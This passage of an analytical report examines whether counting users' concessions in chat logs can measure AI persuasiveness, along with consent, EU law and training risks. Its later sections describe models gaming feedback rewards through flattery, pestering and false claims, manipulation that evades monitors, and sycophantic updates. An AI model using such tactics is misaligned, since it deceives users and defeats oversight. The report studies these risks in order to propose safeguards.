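When comparing models, the company has to correct each model's concession rate separately. In the earlier example of two equally persuasive models, the first had a concession rate of 6.6 per cent and the friendlier one 11.2 per cent, although each persuaded 20 per cent of its users. A survey would show that the first rate was 13.4 points too low and the second 8.8 points too low, and adding these corrections gives 20 per cent for both. If the company instead added the average correction of 11.1 points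 to both, it would get 17.7 and 22.3 per cent and still conclude that the friendlier model was more persuasive.

Prediction-powered inference works even with a poor classifier, but Song and colleagues stress that the surveyed chats must be representative of the rest. If people who changed their minds are more or less likely to answer the survey, the corrected estimate will be wrong, and so will an estimate from the survey alone. The company also must not adjust its classifier using the survey answers it later uses for the correction, because the classifier would then look more accurate than it is.

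The company may want to survey chats about some topics, such as abortion, at a higher rate. Design-based supervised learning, a closely related method, allows this by dividing each surveyed chat's correction by that chat's known chance of being selected. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with free software that can help plan the survey's size.

Linking a survey to chats would also help with a problem Anthropic found when it let three outside groups study Claude conversations. Claude sorted the chats, and the researchers saw only totals. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a badly worded question can put chats into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the chats. The researchers tested their questions on WildChat first, but some that worked there failed on Claude conversations. With a linked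 survey, the users themselves supply the right answers. The correction needs only the four counts inside the table above, which the company could share without showing outsiders any conversations.

### Comparing the ranking with experiments

A second check is whether concession rates put models in the same order as randomised experiments do. The benchmark by Chen and colleagues is a natural choice. In its second experiment, the model always argued against the participant's stated view, as in invited persuasion. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half told the model to rely on information. These are the effects in percentage points, on a yes-or-no version of the attitude question:

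| Model | Both instructions | Plain | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

GPT-5 ranks first with the plain instruction and last with the other. Users who type "change my mind" don't normally say how, so the plain column is probably the fairer comparison. But the standard errors range from about 2 to 5 points, partly because effects varied between issues. Neighbouring models could easily swap places in a repeat of the experiment, so it wouldn't be a serious error for a log-based ranking to put Gemini 3 just ahead of GPT-5.

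A match wouldn't prove much either. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so a useless measure would get the whole order right by chance one time in 24. A correlation between concession rates and measured effects would have to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant with four models, but only about 0.51 with fifteen.

A company normally has logs of only its own models, so it can't reproduce this ranking by itself. It could instead run an experiment and give each model several sets of instructions to get more points to compare. The first petition experiment had 15 such conditions, combining five models with three types of conversation.

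Participants in that experiment also said how much they had learned from the conversation. Across the 15 conditions, the average answer had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured effect on attitudes, which gives some reason to think that at least one self-report could help rank models by persuasiveness. The correlation may come mainly from the instructions, though, since telling a model to supply facts should increase both learning and persuasion. It might be much weaker among models with the same instructions.

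Researchers could start without any company's help, because the data from Hewitt and colleagues' six models are public. They include both measured change and participants' own answers about whether their views had changed. Answering yes to a direct question is easier than volunteering "you convinced me", but if even those answers are unrelated to measured change, it would be hard to trust concessions much.

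### What people do afterwards

Attitude questions are still self-reports, so a third check is to look at behaviour. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 keen readers choose an eBook from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used a search engine that put those books near the top, and others talked to one of five AI models.

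| How participants found a book | Chose a sponsored one |
|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chat, sponsored books shown first | 26.8% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chat, model told to persuade subtly | 40.7% |

The chat format made little difference unless the model had instructions to persuade. Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1, and those the model had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as the others. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that people really wanted the books. This is modest evidence, because only about a third of participants in each group kept their book. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the model had tried to persuade.

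Counting concessions would have missed most of this persuasion. Only 22 per cent of participants in the main persuasion group reported any bias or steering, and people who think they chose freely rarely tell a model that it changed their mind. Invited persuasion is different because the user has asked to be persuaded. But for shopping advice, a company would learn more by counting what people choose than by counting concessions.

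However, behaviour may measure something different from attitudes. In the petition experiments, effects on attitudes and on signing weren't detectably related. How much people said they had learned tracked the effect on attitudes but didn't predict signing. A concession rate could likewise predict attitudes but not action, so the company has to decide which it wants concessions to predict.

The company could give users who have agreed to take part a small choice with real consequences. After an argument about zoos, it might give the user £1 to split between a zoo's breeding programme and a charity that campaigns against zoos. The donation experiment with Save the Children worked in a similar way. The company could also look at later chats, where someone who conceded an argument about meat may start asking for vegetarian recipes. Those chats cost nothing to collect, but they would miss the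 many people who change their diet without consulting a chatbot.

### Which results would settle the question

The company should decide before the study what would count as success. A link between concessions and attitude change among individual users will almost certainly appear, but it wouldn't be enough to count as success.

To validate concession rates as a way to rank models, the company would need to find that models with higher rates also change attitudes more, across a dozen or more models and sets of instructions. A correlation of 0.8 or above would be strong support, especially if it held for models that weren't in the original study. The ranking should also stay much the same when users answer again a month later.

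The quickest way to expose a flaw in the measure would be to vary one model's tone. The company could tell the model to be warm with a random half of users and businesslike with the rest, while keeping its arguments as similar as possible. If the warm version won 50% more concessions but attitudes moved equally far in both groups, concession rates would partly reflect warmth, and the company couldn't use them to compare models with different personalities. It would also cast doubt on the measure if two models with clearly different effects on attitudes had the same concession rate, or if users who conceded returned to their original positions within a month.

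A mixed result is quite likely. Concession rates might track attitudes well between successive versions of one chatbot with the same personality, but badly between chatbots from different companies. The company could then use the rate to decide when a new version needs a proper experiment, but it shouldn't publish a ranking of different companies' chatbots.

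## Consent, privacy and the risk of training models on the measure

The person who proposed comparing models by their users' concessions also asked whether it would be ethical for AI companies to do so, and called the idea a "two-sided weapon". A company that can measure persuasion can try to limit it, but it can also train a model to be more persuasive. The first question, though, is whether users have agreed to have their chats used for either purpose.

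The answer depends on what the company does with them:

| Activity | Companies' terms | EU data-protection law | Research ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting concessions in stored chats | Generally allow it | Needs a special legal ground if labels reveal political or religious views | Few or no human readers, and only totals kept |
| Surveying users | Allow it if users choose to answer | Explicit consent, which users can withdraw | A plain explanation and no penalty for declining |
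| Choosing at random between two models ready for release | Generally allow it | The same grounds as for stored chats | Independent review and a general notice |
| Telling a model at random to argue more forcefully or for a particular side | Rarely mention it | Explicit consent is the safest ground | Agreement in advance and an explanation afterwards |

### Stored chats

Under their 2025 consumer privacy policies, OpenAI and Anthropic could use chats for research and to improve their products, and Google could use Gemini chats to improve its products. All three companies let users keep their chats out of model training. Opting out of training doesn't necessarily stop a company from analyzing a user's chats, but the user might reasonably think it does. A company studying persuasion should leave those users out or tell them plainly that it includes them. Leaving them out could make the models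 look more persuasive than they are, because people who opt out may be warier of AI and harder to persuade.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is stricter than the terms of service. It bars companies from processing special categories of data, which include political opinions, religious beliefs, health and sex life, unless an exception applies. Processing includes using a classifier to label a chat, even if nobody reads it. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that data can fall into these categories even if it reveals such things only indirectly.

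Publishing only totals doesn't solve the privacy problem. Anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR, but to produce them a company first has to infer that a particular user opposed abortion one day and no longer did the next. Companies often justify product analysis by their "legitimate interests", which isn't enough by itself for data that reveals political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs. The exceptions most likely to apply are explicit consent and scientific research, and the research exception requires a basis in EU or national law as well as safeguards for the people concerned. A company could start with harmless subjects, such as whether to learn the piano or the guitar, but that wouldn't measure persuasion on the subjects that worry governments.

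Sharma and colleagues show that a company can study people's chats without reading them. They write that nobody viewed user data without permission, and that privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. Under the same restrictions, a company would need a user's agreement to follow their account for a month and see whether a change of mind had lasted.

### Surveys and experiments on users

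Surveys raise fewer difficulties because people can decline. The *Science* experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues set a reasonable standard, with informed consent from every participant and approval from committees at Oxford, MIT and the UK AI Security Institute. King (2026) reports in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments ended with a debriefing, in which researchers tell participants what the study was really about. King adds that the company is looking for an ethical way to test manipulation of deeply held personal beliefs. Users already bring such beliefs to chatbots, so chat logs could show something about how models handle them without anyone staging a manipulative conversation.

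Experiments on users who haven't agreed to take part have a bad history. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of 689,003 users. Some saw fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academics published the results in 2014. Among users who saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about a tenth of a percentage point.

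The experiment had a tiny effect but provoked a large reaction. The paper said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. Journalists then found that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment. The journal, *PNAS*, published an expression of concern. It accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on human research, but said the study may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and of letting people opt out.

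Facebook's defenders pointed out that the company was always adjusting what people saw, usually without measuring the effect on them. That is a good argument for randomly assigning users to Model A or Model B when a company is about to give everybody one of the two and doesn't know which is better for users. Each person gets a model they might have got anyway. It is a much weaker argument for experiments that create a new risk, such as telling a model to press its case harder with half of the people who ask about abortion.

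A user who types "change my mind" has agreed to hear an argument, but not to hear false statistics or take part in a study. Posters on r/ChangeMyView had also invited arguments, but the secret Zurich experiment on them caused an outcry. For ordinary comparisons between models, a notice and an opt-out are probably enough if someone outside the product team reviews the plan. Studies that change what the model argues, or how hard it argues, should include only users who have agreed in advance.

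### Whether companies have a duty to look

The best argument for AI companies doing this research is that nobody else can. If the earlier guess of 180,000 invited conversations a week on ChatGPT is roughly right, and a fifth of those users change their minds, ChatGPT changes about 36,000 minds a week. If it argued better for one party than for the other, outsiders might find out from experiments, but only the company could see how often this happened in real use. Drug companies have to watch for side effects after a medicine goes on sale because trials miss some of them, and a chatbot that talks to hundreds of millions of people seems at least as good a candidate for monitoring.

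The strongest objection to monitoring is the data it creates. A record of who changed their mind about immigration, and after which argument, would be valuable to a political campaign and dangerous if a repressive government obtained it. The duty to monitor is therefore better understood as a duty to produce totals across users, which gives a company no reason to keep labels on individuals.

European rules now favour monitoring. The EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative systems since February 2025. Recital 29, which explains the ban, describes techniques that impair people's free choice without their being aware of it, or that they can't resist even if they are aware. An honest argument that the user asked for doesn't fit this description, but a model that invented evidence to win might, if significant harm was likely. The ban also covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour,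 whatever their makers intended, so a company's own logs could become evidence against it, and its lawyers might see that as a reason not to measure persuasion.

The EU's code of practice gives companies a reason to look anyway. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code requires providers to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Signatories also have to monitor their models after release. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists suitable methods, including collecting user feedback, logging that preserves privacy, and supporting research by outside academics. Counting concessions could fit under any of these, though the code doesn't require it.

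Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

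Companies' frameworks are vaguer about manipulation than about weapons or hacking. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory. A concession rate wouldn't show whether a model had reached it, because the rate measures neither behaviour nor harm.

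OpenAI has changed its approach to persuasion risk more than once. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and model autonomy. Mowshowitz quotes the framework's "Critical" level, which a model would reach if it could create content persuasive enough "to convince almost anyone" to act on a belief against their interests. When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, it said the risks it tracked should be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable.

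The removal drew criticism. Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. Mowshowitz accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society, but didn't think this relieved OpenAI of responsibility.

Persuasion is probably least likely to meet the last criterion, because it usually works slowly and people can change their minds back. Google recommends only moderate security for manipulative models on the similar grounds that the harm would develop more slowly and society could defend itself. This is reasonable for most beliefs, but an election can't be rerun if voters later change their minds. Chat logs would help with a different criterion, measurability, but only if concessions turned out to track measured attitudes.

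OpenAI brought harmful manipulation back in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published in May to explain how it meets new laws. OpenAI writes that it is still at an early stage in assessing the risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than testing beforehand. This fits poorly with the EU code, which requires model evaluations as well as monitoring. Signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, and may use other criteria only for risks outside the four that companies must always assess. OpenAI's public framework has three tiers for hacking and none for manipulation, although it is a summary and the full version may contain more.

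In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would update the Preparedness Framework. It described changes concerning security, alignment and the monitoring of models in training, but did not mention persuasion.

### Concessions as a training reward

Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's replies and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. Some participants in online discussions of AI persuasion argue that there has been little progress towards superhuman persuasion since about GPT-4o because nobody has an easy way to score how persuasive a reply was. If they are right, a company that learned to identify users' concessions in its chat logs could use them to train more persuasive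 models.

The *Science* experiments suggest that general improvement doesn't reliably make a released model more persuasive, and that the way developers train it matters more. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models of different sizes the same generic chat training, each tenfold increase in training computation was associated with a 1.8-point increase in persuasion. For models as their developers released them, the increase was 0.3 points and could easily have been zero. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o scored 11.8 points, ahead of GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok 3 (9.1), which were probably much larger.

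Hackenburg and colleagues have already built a usable score of persuasiveness. They trained a model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, using 56,283 of the conversations in which they had measured attitudes before and after. The persuading model then drafted at least a dozen replies at each turn, and the scoring model picked one. Among open models, whose parameters anyone can download, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and cut the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A small open model rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points on average.

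Training the open models to imitate the most persuasive conversations made them 4.9 percentage points more accurate but had no detectable effect on their persuasiveness. The newer version of GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one but less accurate, with a share of accurate claims 12.5 percentage points lower.

When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so lying may not be what persuades people. Persuasion rose with the number of checkable claims, and models that make more claims seem to get more of them wrong. An accurate model might be just as persuasive, which is mildly reassuring, but training for persuasion can also make a model less truthful even if the training doesn't reward lying.

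At £12 an hour, the rate in the 2026 study of human persuaders, such a score would cost about £100,000 for nine minutes of talk in each of 56,283 conversations. An AI company could easily afford that, so a lack of data can't be the whole reason that companies haven't trained models to persuade. They may not want to, or may think that customers wouldn't like the result.

Logs would still make it easier to train a model on the measure. A model in training soon writes replies unlike any in the original data, which makes the old scores less reliable. Developers using paid conversations would then have to collect new ones, whereas logs keep arriving. At a concession rate of 6.6 per cent, 180,000 invited conversations a week would yield about 12,000 concessions, and developers would not have to pay participants or ask an ethics committee for approval.

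### What a model would learn

A model trained to win concessions wouldn't necessarily become more persuasive. In the earlier example of a model with a concession rate of 6.6 per cent, raising each of the three quantities behind that rate by one percentage point has a very different effect:

| What improves by one percentage point | Rise in the concession rate |
|---|---|
| Users persuaded (20% to 21%) | 0.23 points |
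| Persuaded users who say so (25% to 26%) | 0.20 points |
| Unpersuaded users who concede anyway (2% to 3%) | 0.80 points |

When a model is trained to win concessions, false ones offer the most reward because most users are unpersuaded. Training will favour false concessions unless they are about three and a half times as hard to obtain as real persuasion, and they are probably easy to obtain. The model could flatter the user, ask "Does that make sense now?" after every reply, or keep going until the user says "fine" to make it stop. It could also retreat to a weaker claim that the user never disputed. Such training could produce a chatbot that is pleasant, evasive and no better at arguing.

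A model trained on this measure would also learn some harmful tactics. It would earn the full reward for a false claim that wins a concession, even if the user later finds out that the claim was false, and for an argument that works by frightening someone.

Experience with approval ratings suggests this worry is realistic. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, such as those in which Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them, got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. A company that trained on those ratings would have rewarded some of the conversations it most wanted to prevent. Only some users rate their chats, so the result may not hold for everyone, and Sharma and colleagues note that people may like deferring to an AI. They also tested a preference model, which scores replies during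 training. Anthropic had built it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that models trained directly on feedback from simulated users can learn manipulative strategies for getting positive ratings, and that standard evaluations can miss them. When the models could reason in private, their reasoning mostly justified whatever training had rewarded, and only some of it looked like deliberate scheming. A monitor that checks for stated plans to manipulate users might therefore miss the manipulation.

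OpenAI had a milder case of this problem in April 2025, when it released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. OpenAI said the update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. "You convinced me" is a more specific signal than a thumbs-up, but the same users give both in the same state of mind.

A more valid measure would be more dangerous as a training reward. If the company replaced concessions with measured attitudes, users who conceded only out of politeness would no longer raise the model's score. Training would instead make the model better at changing minds, whether or not it was right. One hope behind the proposal is that a parameter for persuasiveness, once found, could be controlled for. That might be possible, but anyone who could reduce it could also increase it. Reducing it would also make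 the model worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories, because that ability overlaps with the ability to talk people into them.

### Keeping the measure out of training

The most important safeguard is a rule against training models on the labels. The EU code bars companies from training on outside evaluators' test runs without permission. It has no such rule for labels that companies attach to their own users' chats, but a future version could add one.

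A ban on training models on the concession rate isn't enough if staff use the rate to choose which model to launch. Suppose a company has twelve equally persuasive candidate versions, but differences in tone make their concession rates vary around an average of 7 per cent, with a standard deviation of one point. The highest of the twelve rates will be about 8.6 per cent on average. If the company launches the version with the highest rate and repeats the process every few months, it is selecting for tone even though it never trained on the labels. The rate can therefore be grounds for delaying a launch or investigating a model, but it should never count in the model's favour.

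Rewarding a low rate of user concessions would also be a mistake, because the easiest way for a model to achieve one is to refuse to argue or to argue badly. Users who asked for a good argument would be worse off.

Restricting access works best when the company stores little data. Training a model on the measure requires the text of the chats with a label on each. Totals are not enough, so the company can delete the individual labels once it has counted them, which also suits the GDPR. Deleting them would make a stolen archive less useful, and the *Science* result with a small open model suggests that a thief would need only modest computing power to exploit a labeled one. However, nobody can check labels that have been deleted. To allow some checking, the company could keep the few thousand labeled chats from users who agreed to a survey, and store them where the people who train its models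 can't reach them.

Only an outside audit can show the public whether a company follows such rules. The EU code gives independent evaluators free access to a company's most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and companies can't normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access would help evaluators test how persuasive a model can be, but they can't easily tell what its developers rewarded just by talking to it. For that, an auditor would need to see the list of reward signals and the launch criteria. The AI Office could ask for both, and neither contains users' chats.

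If companies publish totals, journalists and regulators can ask why a model's concession rate has doubled. But a public ranking of models by persuasiveness would also show campaigns and advertisers which one to buy, and developers might try to raise their models' rank. It would be safer to publish changes between versions of the same model, along with how often the model argued each side and how often it used manipulative tactics.

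A persuasion score should also appear next to a measure of accuracy. A company that reported only the percentage of claims that were inaccurate could greatly understate how many inaccurate claims its users had heard. In the most persuasive conditions in the *Science* experiments, 29.7 per cent of the model's claims were inaccurate, slightly less than double the average of 16.0 per cent. But the model also made 22.1 claims per conversation instead of 5.6, so users heard about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation instead of 0.9, or about seven times as many.

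Accuracy works better as a requirement than as part of a combined score with persuasion. If false claims can raise the combined score by persuading more people, training will teach the model to make them. A company could instead count a gain in persuasion only if the number of false claims did not rise. A model can still mislead people with true statements by leaving out those that support the other side, and many of the questions users want to argue about, such as whether to forgive a brother, have few facts to check.
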